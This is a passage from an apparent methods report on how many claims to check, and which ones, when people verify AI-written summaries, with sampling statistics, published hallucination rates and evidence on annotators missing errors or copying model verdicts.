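| 5 | 20% | 2% | Under 0.1% | 10 |

If one claim is false, the chance of catching it equals the share of claims judged. Judging 22 of the 24 claims gives a 92% chance and judging 23 gives 96%, so a checker who wants a 95% chance has to judge 23. Skipping one claim saves less than a minute of a check that takes about 45 minutes, including reading. Judging half the claims saves about a fifth of the time but leaves a 50% chance of missing the error.

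In the last column, a sample succeeds if it includes at least one false claim. Finding one is enough to reject a summary under the all-or-nothing rule, but correcting the summary requires finding them all. When two of 24 claims are false, a sample of 12 includes both only 24% of the time.

A random sample can therefore show that a summary contains an error much more easily than it can show that the summary contains none. How much reassurance comes from finding no errors in half the claims depends on how errors arise. Suppose each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false. A 24-claim summary then has a 38% chance of containing at least one false claim. If a reviewer checks 12 claims and finds them all true, the other 12 still have a 22% chance of containing at least one false claim, the same as before the check. If errors instead cluster in a few bad summaries, finding none in half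 the claims is evidence that the summary is not one of them, and the remaining risk is lower.

How a summary is split into claims also affects the chance of missing an error. In the dam example, decontextualisation copied the wrong surname into four claims, but the wrong month appeared in only one. If the list had 24 claims, a random sample of 12 would miss the wrong surname 5% of the time and the wrong month 50% of the time.

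Checking the same number of claims in a longer text is less likely to catch a given error. If one of the 300 claims in a research report is false, a random sample of 40 will miss it 87% of the time. If nine are false, the sample will still miss all of them 27% of the time.

### What a clean sample shows about a system

For a system estimate, the claims come from many summaries, and no particular claim has to be in the sample. If a share p of the system's claims is false, the chance that n independently chosen claims are all true is (1 − p)ⁿ. A researcher who finds no errors can ask how large p could be and still produce a clean sample 5% of the time:

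(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 60 sampled claims contain no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 error-free claims, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The same arithmetic set the minimum number of test documents that Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) needed for *CARE*, a program that points clinicians to possible errors in medical summaries. They wanted 95% confidence that the program would overlook, on average, no more than 15% of the important omissions in a document. They tested its settings on documents with labelled omissions. Even if a setting overlooked nothing, they needed at least 19 documents to reach that confidence, because 0.85¹⁸ is slightly above 0.05 and 0.85¹⁹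 is slightly below. With only 15 documents, the program could only show clinicians the entire source.

The rule of three assumes that the claims are independent, which is doubtful when many of them come from the same summary. Sixty clean claims from three summaries show that those three are good, but they are weak evidence about the rest of the system's output. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM on questions about documents and found hallucinations, meaning unsupported content, in 12 of 40 responses. The hallucinations tended to cluster together, which is some evidence against independence. However, the test was small and did not use summaries, so it gives little indication of how strong the clustering would be in a summarising system.

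### How many claims to take from each summary

The earlier comparison between checking 24 claims from each of 10 summaries and 12 claims from each of 20 counted only judgements, not the time needed to read each source. When that time is included, there is an optimal number of claims to check per summary.

For s summaries with m random claims from each, squaring the earlier formula for the standard error gives a variance of about

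B/s + W/(s × m)

A true claim scores 0 and a false one scores 1. B is the variance of these scores between summaries, and W is the variance within them. Judging more claims per summary reduces only the term containing W.

The total time is s × (R + m × c), where R is the time to learn one source and c the time per claim. For a fixed total time, the best m is the one that makes the variance multiplied by the time as small as possible:

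(B + W/m) × (R + m × c) = B × R + W × c + B × c × m + W × R/m

The first two terms on the right don't depend on m. The third grows with m and the fourth shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives

m = √((R/c) × (W/B))

Suppose that 10% of a system's claims are false and that the rate varies between summaries with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance between summaries, B, is then 0.01. A single claim's total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the variance within summaries, W, is 0.08, and W/B is 8. Suppose also that learning a source takes as long as judging 26 claims, or about 18 minutes at 41 seconds a claim. The best number of claims to check per summary, m, is then √(26 × 8), or about 14.

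The table shows what a researcher with 40 hours could achieve under these assumptions.

| Claims judged per summary | Summaries checked | Standard error of the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 129 | 2.64 points |
| 5 | 112 | 1.52 points |
| 14 | 87 | 1.34 points |
| 24 (all) | 70 | 1.38 points |

Judging only one claim per summary is wasteful because the researcher spends nearly all the time reading. In this example, judging 14 of the 24 claims in each summary makes the system estimate only about 3% more precise than judging all 24, and judging all 24 also gives a full check of 70 individual summaries.

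When a source takes a long time to read, it is better to check more claims per document, because each further claim adds little to the time already spent reading. If Kim and colleagues had needed to pay people to read the books, R would have been about 70 times c. With W/B still at 8, the best m would be about 24, which is roughly all the claims in one of their summaries. With shorter sources, it is better to check fewer claims in each document and cover more documents. If an article takes only as long to read as two claims take to judge, the best m is 4.

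The ratio R/c is uncertain even for a single project. Based on the times that Krishna and colleagues recorded for stories, it is about 9 if the slow early judgements already include the reading, which makes the best m 8. If the reading is separate, the ratio is about 40 and the best m is 18.

The best m also changes when errors are rare. If only 1% of claims are false, and the rate varies between summaries with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, W/B rises to 98 and the best m is about 50. That is more claims than the summary contains, so the researcher should judge every claim. The best m is smaller if the errors are concentrated in a few summaries. If one summary in ten has 10% of its claims false and the rest have none, the overall rate is still 1%, but W/B is 10 and the best m is about 16. A pilot in which people judge every claim in a few dozen summaries would give a rough idea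 of which case applies.

### The 2023 caveat and current error rates

Krishna and colleagues gave a caveat about summaries with very few errors, but noted that the systems of the time made many. The formula for missing every error supports their response for weak systems. If five of 24 claims are false, a sample of half the claims misses all five only 2% of the time, but if only one is false, the sample misses it 50% of the time. Whether their response still holds therefore depends on how many errors current systems make.

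Human-judged error rates for models from 2025 and 2026 are scarce, and few of them are per claim. The largest sentence-level study, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), used a 2023 version of GPT-4. Two doctors checked each sentence of 450 clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The reviewers found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%.

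That average covers 18 experiments, mostly with different prompts and ways of producing the notes. One method, which first broke the transcript into atomic facts, produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the total. The final version of another method produced three in 25 notes. An error rate measured for a model may therefore be a poor estimate for a product that uses the same model with different instructions.

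Bedi and colleagues had two clinicians check 46 medical summaries by Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from the end of 2024. Of 772 sentences, one clinician marked 47 as unsupported and the other 36, an average of 5.4%. Only 30 sentences were on both lists, so even this rate depends considerably on who does the checking. Bedi and colleagues also tested summaries by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but used a model to label the errors in those.

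*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a paper by the research group of the clinical software company Augnito, reports a higher figure. Human annotators judged 10.4% of the claims in AI-written clinical notes to be hallucinated. The paper doesn't name the model that wrote the notes. A model instructed to reject everything not explicitly stated in the conversation put the rate at 35.2%, because it also rejected medical paraphrases and reasonable inferences. With instructions to accept these, the rate fell to 9.1%. Augnito benefits from the more generous definition because it sells such software, but the human annotators' figure supports that definition.

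The best evidence from human reviewers on a named 2025 model comes from a hospital pilot. Stanford University (2026) reported that physicians found inaccuracies in 20% of 100 AI-written discharge summaries (records of a patient's hospital stay) and hallucinations in 2%. According to epocrates, a medical information service, the system used Gemini 2.5 Pro and checked its own drafts for hallucinations before doctors saw them. The percentages are of summaries, not claims, and come from doctors using the summaries at work, so a claim-by-claim check might have found more errors.

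If each discharge summary had 24 claims and errors fell independently, finding inaccuracies in 20% of summaries would mean that about 0.9% of claims were inaccurate. This conversion is rough because neither assumption comes from the pilot.

*Faithful by Design* (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The three models summarised clinical trials for different audiences, and one annotator scored 51 of their outputs. Unsupported claims had the worst average score of six categories, 1.55 on a scale where 1 is a clear violation and 3 is fully faithful. This suggests unsupported claims were common, but a score for a whole output can't be converted into a rate per claim.

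The next table applies the rates to a summary with 24 claims. It treats sentence rates as claim rates and assumes that errors are independent. The first row is a hypothetical weak system, included for comparison. If a is the probability that 12 claims are all true, and the summary has at least one error, a sample of half the claims misses every error with probability a/(1 + a).

| Model and text | Share of units false | Expected false claims in 24 | Chance of at least one | Chance that a half-sample misses them all, if there are any |
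|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed weak system | 20% | 4.8 | Over 99% | 6% |
| Unnamed model, clinical notes | 10.4% | 2.5 | 93% | 21% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, medical summaries | 5.4% | 1.3 | 74% | 34% |
| GPT-4, clinical notes | 1.47% | 0.4 | 30% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, discharge summaries | About 0.9% | 0.2 | 20% | 47% |

As errors become rarer, a faulty summary is more likely to contain just one, so the chance that a random half of its claims includes no errors approaches 50%. The 2023 argument for partial annotation no longer holds when errors are this rare.

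Users of better systems are still less likely to accept a faulty summary. Under these assumptions, the summary contains a false claim and the half-sample misses it in 25% of all checks for Llama-3.3-70B and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But most of this difference comes from the summariser rather than the checking. An unchecked Gemini summary has a 20% chance of containing a false claim, and a half-sample that finds no errors lowers this only to about 11%.

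The definition of an error also affects how safe sampling looks. At the strict judge's rate of 35.2%, a half-sample would miss every error less than 1% of the time, compared with 21% at the human rate for the same notes. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. A calculation based on one of these rates is useful only if the user agrees with the definition behind that rate.

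Comparing two systems also requires checking more claims when errors are rare. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two systems with the usual 5% significance test. If one makes errors in 10% of claims and the other in 20%, about 200 independent claims from each are enough. If the rates are 1% and 2%, the developer needs about 2,300 from each. At 24 claims per summary, that is nearly 100 summaries per system instead of eight or nine, and more if errors cluster.

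### When one false claim matters more than the rest

These calculations treat every false claim alike, as the usual score F does. Suppose that a summary of a patient's treatment has 24 claims, and the only false one is the dose of a drug. F is 0.96. If a checker judges a random half of the claims, the score is 0.92 when the sample includes the dose and 1.00 when it doesn't.

Krishna and colleagues acknowledged that some units matter more than others, such as those describing the patients studied, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome in medical summaries. They suggested giving such units more weight, but noted that importance varies between fields and readers.

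Weighting claims by importance makes the score more accurate only if someone checks the important claim. If the wrong dose counts 100 times as much as each of the other 23 claims, the full weighted score falls to 0.19. A random half-sample gives 0.10 if it includes the dose and 1.00 if it doesn't, so the summary still looks perfect half the time. The checker can avoid this by always including the dose in the sample.

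Asgari and colleagues called a hallucination major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and 84 of the 191 met that test. Major hallucinations affected 0.65% of sentences, or about one for every five notes, and were most common in the section setting out the plan for the patient. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 460 sentences without a major hallucination to show that a new version had a lower rate.

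*CuraView* (2026) argues for counting errors per document, since a low error rate per sentence can still mean a substantial risk to each patient. It cites an earlier comparison of hospital discharge summaries, in which AI-written versions averaged 2.91 errors and physicians' versions 1.82. Those counts include omissions, not only false claims. Counting errors per document also doesn't measure their severity. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 visits, individual errors had a low potential for harm on average.

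Weighting by severity can change which system looks better. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* compared five models on questions about orthodontic treatment. Hallucinations were seven times as common as errors with clinical consequences. The models' hallucination rates differed by up to 27 percentage points, but their rates of consequential errors differed by at most 6 points, too little to separate any two models reliably. The study did not test summarising, and many of the serious errors followed from false information planted in the questions. Even so, the result shows that a sample large enough to compare overall error rates can be too small to compare rates of consequential errors.

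Some serious faults, such as omissions, won't appear in any sample of a summary's claims. Asgari and colleagues found 286 major omissions, more than three times the number of major hallucinations. In the Stanford pilot, the only summary that a physician rated likely to cause moderate harm said that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course of treatment and that the oral antibiotics were a precaution for an unrelated condition. A checker could have confirmed the change of antibiotics without noticing these omissions. Independent reviewers later concluded that the summary posed no risk.

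## Errors that human checkers miss in the claims they do read

The probabilities of missing an error given so far assume a sensitivity of 1, which means that a checker who reads a false claim always marks it as false. Real sensitivity is hard to measure because it requires knowing which claims are false, and that knowledge usually comes from the same kind of checking. To estimate it, researchers can check the same summaries in several ways and pool the errors they find, or plant errors and count how many the checkers catch.

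### Three checks of the same summaries

In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) pooled the errors from three checks. Three language models each summarised the same 32 amateur short stories from Reddit, producing 96 summaries. The stories averaged 767 words and the summaries 139, so a checker could reread a whole story in a few minutes.

Three freelancers judged every sentence of every summary and gave a reason for each sentence they marked as unfaithful. A summary failed if at least two of them marked the same sentence. Agreement was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85, and 63.5% of the summaries passed. Most projects would have accepted these labels as correct.

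Subbiah and colleagues ran two more checks. In one, three of the researchers labelled each summary as a whole, then discussed their disagreements until they resolved them. This took about ten hours. All three had agreed on only 46% of the summaries before the discussions. In the other, GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary, and three new freelancers responded in writing to each suggestion before labelling the summary.

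To merge the results, the researchers accepted every failure found by the sentence check and by their own check. They reviewed the failures from the model-assisted check by hand and discarded the mistaken ones. Under the merged labels, 37.5% of the summaries were faithful. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Check | Fleiss' kappa | Unfaithful summaries found, of 60 | Faithful summaries wrongly failed, of 36 |
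|---|---|---|---|
| Three freelancers, sentence by sentence | 0.85 | 35 (58%) | 0 |
| Three researchers, whole summaries, with discussion | 0.27 | 43 (72%) | 0 |
| Three freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions, whole summaries | 0.23 | 50 (83%) | 15 |

The sentence check found 58% of the unfaithful summaries, which Subbiah and colleagues round up to two thirds. It found the fewest errors and had by far the highest agreement, although kappas for sentences and whole summaries are not directly comparable. The two zeros arise because the merging rule treated every failure from those checks as correct.

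Only 20 summaries failed all three checks, and 12 failed just one. In one summary that only the model-assisted group caught, the same man rejects and insults the main character, but in the story the insult comes from his husband.

The percentages probably overstate how well all three checks perform, because the merged list contains only errors that at least one of them found. The total number of faulty summaries can be estimated from the overlap between two checks, just as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches. The sentence check marked 35 summaries as failing, the researchers marked 43, and 24 were marked by both. If the two checks were independent, the expected total would be 35 × 43 / 24, or about 63. The true number may be higher, because both checks catch obvious errors most easily, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

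On the other hand, some of the listed errors are debatable. For example, one summary calls a dog Tomorrow, which is the name the dog in the story thinks it has. The figures also count summaries rather than individual errors, so a summary counts as found even if the checkers caught one error in it and missed another. The sensitivity for single errors could therefore be below 58%.

Pass rates depended heavily on who did the checking. In a pilot on the same summaries, Mechanical Turk workers passed 97%, Upwork freelancers passed 64%, and the researchers passed 45%.

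Newer models' errors also seemed harder to see. All three freelancers had marked the same sentence in nine of the 15 summaries by the three older models that failed the sentence check, but in only five of the 20 failed summaries by the three newer models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3. The newer models had summarised different and longer stories, which may explain part of the change. If the trend has continued since then, checkers may miss a larger share of the errors that remain today.

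Missed errors can also make an automatic checker look as good as a person. Subbiah and colleagues tested the method from *FABLES*, with GPT-4 judging each extracted claim. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful summaries and the accuracy on unfaithful ones. GPT-4 scored 67% and the researchers 69% against the sentence-check labels, but GPT-4 scored 65% and the researchers 86% against the merged labels. The researchers' score rose partly because the merged labels included their own findings.

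### How checkers can agree and still miss errors

Checkers agree with one another when they all overlook the same error. In one *STORYSUMM* story, the narrator invites a woman to dinner on Valentine's Day and keeps repeating that her heart is his. He means this literally, because he plans to kill her and eat her heart. One summary says that he dreams of finding love, and the sentence check passed that claim. Almost everyone thinks of the romantic reading first, and a checker has to reread the early lines to see that it is wrong.

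The pattern of misses matters. Suppose 10 of 100 sentences are unfaithful, and each of three annotators catches six of the unfaithful sentences and flags no faithful ones.

| | All miss the same four | Each misses four at random |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Errors that at least two annotators mark | 60% | 65% |
| Errors that at least one annotator marks | 60% | 94% |

The annotators are equally good in both columns. Kappa is lower when they miss different errors, but reviewers who follow up every mark will find almost all the errors. If the annotators all miss the same errors, they agree perfectly, and a fourth annotator of the same kind would find no more of them.

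A majority rule can also discard errors that a checker noticed. Subbiah and colleagues required two marks on the same sentence, so a single freelancer may have spotted errors in some of the 25 unfaithful summaries that passed, but been outvoted. Having another person judge every lone mark would recover such cases, but it would also mean reviewing more false alarms.

The kappa of 0.85 is a little puzzling, because in 21 of the 35 summaries that failed the sentence check, one freelancer had accepted the sentence that the other two marked. If each failed summary had only one marked sentence, kappa could not have exceeded 0.75. It could be higher if some summaries had several sentences that all three marked.

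Annotators can also agree because one defers to the other. In a pilot for *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues found that second annotators whose expertise did not quite match the topic often deferred to the main annotator, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

### Specialists tested on planted errors

Huang and colleagues measured missed errors more directly. They hired PhD students to check AI-written research reports on questions the students had proposed, in fields where they had published. About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Of these 143 claims, 120 were sentences from the reports that the researchers had made false, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The students knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

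The students, working alone, classified 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8%), despite reporting high confidence. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of the claims were planted errors. The students caught between 64 of those errors, if they classified all 23 true claims correctly, and 87, if they classified none of the true claims correctly. Their sensitivity was therefore between 53% and 73%.

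When Huang and colleagues later revealed the test claims, the students agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers. The planted errors, like those in the story summaries, were clear once someone pointed them out.

The students then went through three rounds of disputes. In each round, a stronger AI checker judged the claims. Where its verdict differed from the current label, it gave its evidence, and the student decided which side had the better case. Accuracy on the test claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3% and finally 90.9%. Huang and colleagues count four rounds because they include the unaided one. By the same reasoning as before, the final sensitivity was at least 89%.

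These figures may not carry over to summaries. The students had to check each claim against the scientific literature, which is much harder than searching one document. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make on their own. Errors were also common in this material, and 27% of even the claims the researchers had not altered were unsupported. Someone checking a good summary may see no errors for hours and become less watchful.

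### Whether help from a model improves accuracy or only agreement

The hidden tests also give the best evidence on what people do with a model's advice, because the students had committed to an answer before seeing the advice. The table shows what happened to the 143 test claims in the first round of disputes, with counts calculated from the reported percentages.

| Student alone | Model | Student after seeing the model's case | Claims |
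|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

The model alone was right about 73% of the claims. With its help, the students reached 80%, better than either had done alone. They accepted 32 of the 40 corrections they needed and only four of the 23 that would have misled them. They fixed none of the 16 claims that both had got wrong, because a claim came back for review only when the model's answer differed from theirs. Some of the improvement may have come simply from rechecking, since no group of students rechecked its answers without a model.

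The freelancers in the *STORYSUMM* project did less well. They saw GPT-4's suggestions before giving their own verdicts, and they wrongly failed 15 of the 36 faithful summaries. GPT-4's instructions contributed to this by requiring it to name a possible inconsistency even if there was none. In one story, a woman says a curse was aimed at her father, with her as its "vessel". GPT-4 suggested the summary was wrong to call her a victim of the curse, and the freelancers agreed, although she suffers from it throughout the story. They rejected two other false suggestions about the same summary.

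When checkers are given advice, higher agreement among them doesn't show that the advice was good, because they may merely have followed it. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *UniSumEval*, had crowd workers judge 8,133 sentences from AI-written summaries, with three workers per sentence. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.28 when the workers apparently had only highlighted source passages as help. It rose to 0.55 when they also saw the verdict of the model Claude 2.1, and to 0.63 when they saw its reasons as well. If every worker had copied the verdict, alpha would have been 1, however often Claude was wrong.

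Lee and colleagues included predetermined answers in a fifth of the tasks to catch workers who endorsed whatever Claude said. They also point out that workers overruled 19% of the errors Claude flagged and 2.6% of its "no error" verdicts. But workers still gave the same answer as Claude in 96% of all judgements.

The next year, an overlapping team built a new collection called MSumBench, described in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), in which crowd workers saw arguments for both sides. One model instance argued that a sentence was faithful, another argued that it wasn't, and a third reviewed the arguments and gave a tentative verdict. Two specialists then relabelled 624 sentences each from UniSumEval and MSumBench, discussing them until they agreed. Against the specialists' labels, the workers' labels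 had a balanced accuracy of 80% in UniSumEval and 93% in MSumBench. Average agreement didn't reflect this difference, with an alpha of 0.60 in UniSumEval and 0.58 in MSumBench.

In UniSumEval, 95% of the workers' wrong labels matched the model's. Min and colleagues conclude that most of these mistakes came from workers blindly endorsing the model. On a yes-or-no question, a worker's wrong answer matches the model's only if the model is also wrong. If the workers had judged independently, the share of their mistakes that matched would have been close to the model's error rate, which was surely far below 95%. Copying would explain the result, but so would subtle errors that both the model and the workers missed.

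Results from workers who saw no verdict could have separated these explanations, but the comparison included no such group. It tested one form of assistance against another, and the two collections also used different summaries and assisting models. The result supports showing people both sides of a case, but it does not establish how accurate the workers would have been without assistance.

Old labels can influence a new project, as a model's verdict can. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, needed labels for 734 claims from new summaries of books in the *FABLES* collection. They labelled 48% of the claims as faithful without a fresh check, because those claims restated information that the earlier annotators had accepted. This saved much reading, but if an earlier annotator had wrongly accepted a claim, the mistake carried over, and nearly every original label was one reader's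 judgement.

### Unread claims and overlooked errors together

A checker finds an error only by reading the false claim and recognising that it is false. If the checker chooses claims at random, the expected result is

share of errors found = sampling fraction × sensitivity

A checker who reads half the claims with a sensitivity of 0.6, which is close to the figures from both projects, finds 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, of the errors. The same checker would find 60% by reading every claim.

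Sensitivity may be higher in a half-sample, because in their pilot Huang and colleagues saw attention fall after the first several claims of a long session. But even with perfect attention, someone who reads half the claims finds only half the errors on average, which is fewer than they would find by reading every claim with a sensitivity of 0.6.

Overlooked errors considerably raise the risk that a false claim in a single summary goes undetected. If one of 24 claims is false, a random sample of half the claims has a 50% chance of including it but only a 30% chance of catching it. If two are false, overlooked errors raise the chance of missing both from 24% to 49%.

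Missed errors also make a clean result less reassuring. Suppose 20% of a system's summaries contain exactly one false claim. If a checker reads half the claims in a summary and finds nothing wrong, the chance that the summary is faulty falls only to 15%. If the checker reads every claim and finds nothing wrong, it falls to 9%. If a second checker, who misses different errors, also reads every claim and finds nothing wrong, it falls to about 4%.

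When checkers miss errors, they also bias the estimate of a system's error rate, which random sampling alone does not do. If 5% of claims are false and the checkers recognise 60% of those, the measured rate will settle at 3% as they judge more claims. With about 70 independent claims, the standard error is already as small as this bias of two percentage points, and judging more claims reduces only the standard error.

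False alarms push the estimate the other way. If a is the share of true claims that checkers wrongly reject, then

measured error rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × a

When errors are rare, false alarms can outnumber the real errors that checkers catch. Suppose 1% of claims are false, and checkers catch 60% of those but also wrongly reject 1% of the true claims. The measured error rate is then 1.6%, and more than 60% of the rejected claims are actually true. One cause of false alarms is that checkers see only part of the source. Metropolitansky and Larson gave annotators the nine or ten news articles most relevant to each claim, but the annotators could not settle 13% of the claims without other articles.

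Despite these biases, two systems can still be compared fairly if checkers catch the same share of each system's errors, but they may not. If 4% of one system's claims are false and checkers catch three quarters of them, while 2% of a better system's claims are false and checkers catch half, the measured rates are 3% and 1%. The better system then appears to have a third as many errors as the other, when it actually has half as many.

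### When a second look is worth more than another claim

At a sensitivity of 0.6, a checker has a 60% chance of catching an error in a claim they read. A second checker can catch only the errors that the first missed, so if their misses are independent, the second reading catches another 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, of errors. Unread claims should therefore come first, unless a second reading takes less than 40% as long as a first or the claim matters much more than the rest.

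Adding a checker takes more time when the source is long, because every new checker has to learn the source. The next table repeats the earlier times for a story summary with 30 claims and adds the share of errors found. It assumes that each checker's sensitivity is 0.6 and that somebody follows up every mark.

| Plan | Total time | Errors found if misses are independent | Errors found if everyone misses the same ones |
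|---|---|---|---|
| One person, half the claims | 39 min | 30% | 30% |
| One person, all the claims | 49 min | 60% | 60% |
| Two people, a different half each | 77 min | 60% | 60% |
| Two people, all the claims each | 98 min | 84% | 60% |
| Three people, a random half each | 116 min | 66% | 53% |

Two full checks of one summary find more errors in either case than three random half-samples, and take 18 minutes less. Dividing the claims between two people finds no more errors than one person would find alone, and takes more than 50% longer.

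A second full check adds more when the checkers miss different errors, and the *STORYSUMM* results suggest that using a different method helps. The researchers caught 19 of the 25 unfaithful summaries that the sentence check had missed, although this share is inflated because the 25 don't include summaries whose errors everyone missed. Another three freelancers following the same instructions would probably have missed many of the same errors, so a project would do better to give the second checker a different task, such as labelling the whole summary or judging a list of suspected errors.

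A second check takes less time when people review only the claims where a model disagrees with them, because they already know the material. The three rounds of this in the *DeepFact* project took 53% as much expert time as the original check and raised the number of correct answers on the test claims from 87 to 130, a gain of 43. If the students had spent that time on new claims with the same mix of tests, at the same speed and sensitivity, they would have found another 34 to 46 planted errors, so the second checks were about as productive as checking new claims would have been.

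Reviewing only some of the disputes still brought most of the benefit. When Huang and colleagues replayed the results with a random half of the disputes going to the students in each round, accuracy reached 85.3%. With three quarters, it reached 89.5%.

When estimating a system's error rate, a project can correct the bias by rechecking some of the claims. One person judges all the sampled claims, then a more thorough team rechecks a random subset, including claims the first person accepted. If the first person caught 12 of the 20 errors the team finds in the subset, sensitivity is about 0.6, and the project can adjust the overall error rate to match. A correction based on only 20 errors is rough, and it doesn't account for errors the team also misses. When errors are rare, finding even 20 may require rechecking thousands of claims, so planting known errors among the real claims may be the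 only practical way to measure sensitivity.

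## Choosing which claims to check by risk and importance

A random sample gives every claim the same chance of selection, however trivial or doubtful. A reviewer with limited time would rather check claims that matter or are likely to be false. Reviewers can judge importance from the text. To judge risk, they can have a language model check every claim first and use its verdicts as a rough guide.

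Huang and colleagues used both kinds of information to choose 40 sentences from each AI-written research report in the *DeepFact* project.

### Quotas for importance and weights for risk

Their scheme sorts claims into five levels, according to what the report would lose without them. The main conclusion depends on a level 5 claim. Level 4 holds the key evidence for those claims, level 3 secondary evidence and level 2 background details. Level 1 is for irrelevant or redundant statements. The sampling then takes four steps:

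1. Set a quota for each level. For a sample of N claims, level i gets N × pᵢ places, rounded down, where pᵢ is the share chosen for that level. The paper's example gives levels 5 to 1 shares of 40%, 35%, 20%, 5% and 0%. A sample of 40 then has 16, 14, 8, 2 and 0 places.
2. Give each claim a risk weight. An automatic checker labels every claim as supported or not. The weight w is 1 for a supported claim and ρ for any other, where ρ is a number greater than 1.
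3. Adjust the quotas. If a level has too few claims to fill its places, the spare places go to levels that have claims left over, in proportion.
4. Draw claims at random within each level, without putting any back. The chance of drawing claim j is

Pr(j) = wⱼ / (sum of the weights in that level)

Suppose level 5 has 100 claims, the checker flags 20 of them as unsupported, and ρ is 3. The weights add up to (20 × 3) + (80 × 1) = 140, so the first draw picks a particular flagged claim with probability 3/140 and a particular unflagged claim with probability 1/140. After 16 draws, each flagged claim has about a 32% chance of being in the sample and each unflagged claim about 12%. Without the weights, every claim would have a 16% chance.

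It makes sense to assess a claim's importance separately from its risk of being false, because one may not predict the other. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, annotators marked whether each claim in an AI-written answer addressed the question directly or only added related information. Among the claims that web pages could confirm or refute, about 22% were false in each group. The annotators also seem to have judged importance consistently. When two more people relabelled 50 of the claims, all the importance labels matched for 96% of them.

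### What targeting finds and what it leaves

Suppose a set of summaries contains 200 claims, 14 of them false. A model flags 20 claims, of which 10 are false. The other four false claims are among the 180 that the model accepts. A person has time to check 40 claims.

A random sample of 40 claims will include 2.8 of the 14 false ones on average. If the person instead checks all 20 flagged claims and a random 20 of the others, those 40 will include an average of 10 + 4 × 20/180, or about 10.4, false claims.

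Targeted checking makes the person less likely to catch errors that the model misses. A false claim that the model accepted has a one in nine chance of being checked under the targeted plan, compared with one in five under random sampling. The chance of missing all four of these claims rises from 41% to 62%. If a model consistently misses one type of error, using its flags to choose claims means the person checks fewer errors of that type.

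The 20 random checks are needed to learn how many false claims the model misses, even though they find only 0.4 on average. They still provide only weak evidence, because even if all 20 claims turn out to be true, the 180 accepted claims could include more than 20 false ones.

### Estimating an error rate from a targeted sample

The targeted sample also overstates the overall error rate. On average, 26% of its 40 claims are false, compared with 7% of all 200.

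The remedy is to divide each result by the claim's chance of selection. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

error rate = (1/N) × sum of (yⱼ / πⱼ) over the sampled claims

Here N is the total number of claims, yⱼ is 1 if claim j is false and 0 if it is true, and πⱼ is the chance that claim j is sampled. The flagged claims were certain to be sampled, so each false one counts once. The others had a one in nine chance, so each false one counts nine times.

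If the 20 random checks find no false claims, the estimate is 10/200, or 5%. If they find one, it is 19/200, or 9.5%, and if they find two, it is 14%. No single sample can give the true figure of 7%, but the average estimate over all possible samples is exactly 7%, so the estimator is unbiased even though individual estimates are imprecise.

The best way to divide the 40 checks depends on their purpose. The standard errors in the table are for the weighted estimate.

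| How the person spends 40 checks | False claims reached, of 14 | Chance of checking a false claim that the model accepted | Standard error of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 at random | 2.8 | 20% | 3.6 points |
| All 20 flagged, 20 others | 10.4 | 11% | 2.8 points |
| 11 flagged, 29 others | 6.1 | 16% | 2.5 points |

Reviewers should check every flagged claim if they want to correct the summaries. To estimate the system's accuracy, they should check only some of them, because most of the uncertainty comes from the much larger group of claims that the model accepted.

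The scheme in *DeepFact* would need changes before it could be used for a system estimate. With a quota of 0%, level 1 claims have no chance of selection, so no weighting can make the sample represent them. The formula in step 4 also gives a claim's chance of selection in a single draw, which is about 2% in the example with 100 claims, while its chance of being in the finished sample is about 32%. Dividing by the single-draw chance would make each error count about 15 times too much. A simple solution is to decide in advance how many flagged and unflagged claims to draw from each level. Each claim's chance of selection is then the number drawn from its group divided by the number in that group.

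### Correcting a model's count with a human sample

A project can also start from the model's own error rate and use human judgements to correct it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in the journal *Science* in 2023. In its simplest form,

error rate = model's rate on all claims + (people's rate − model's rate) on a random sample

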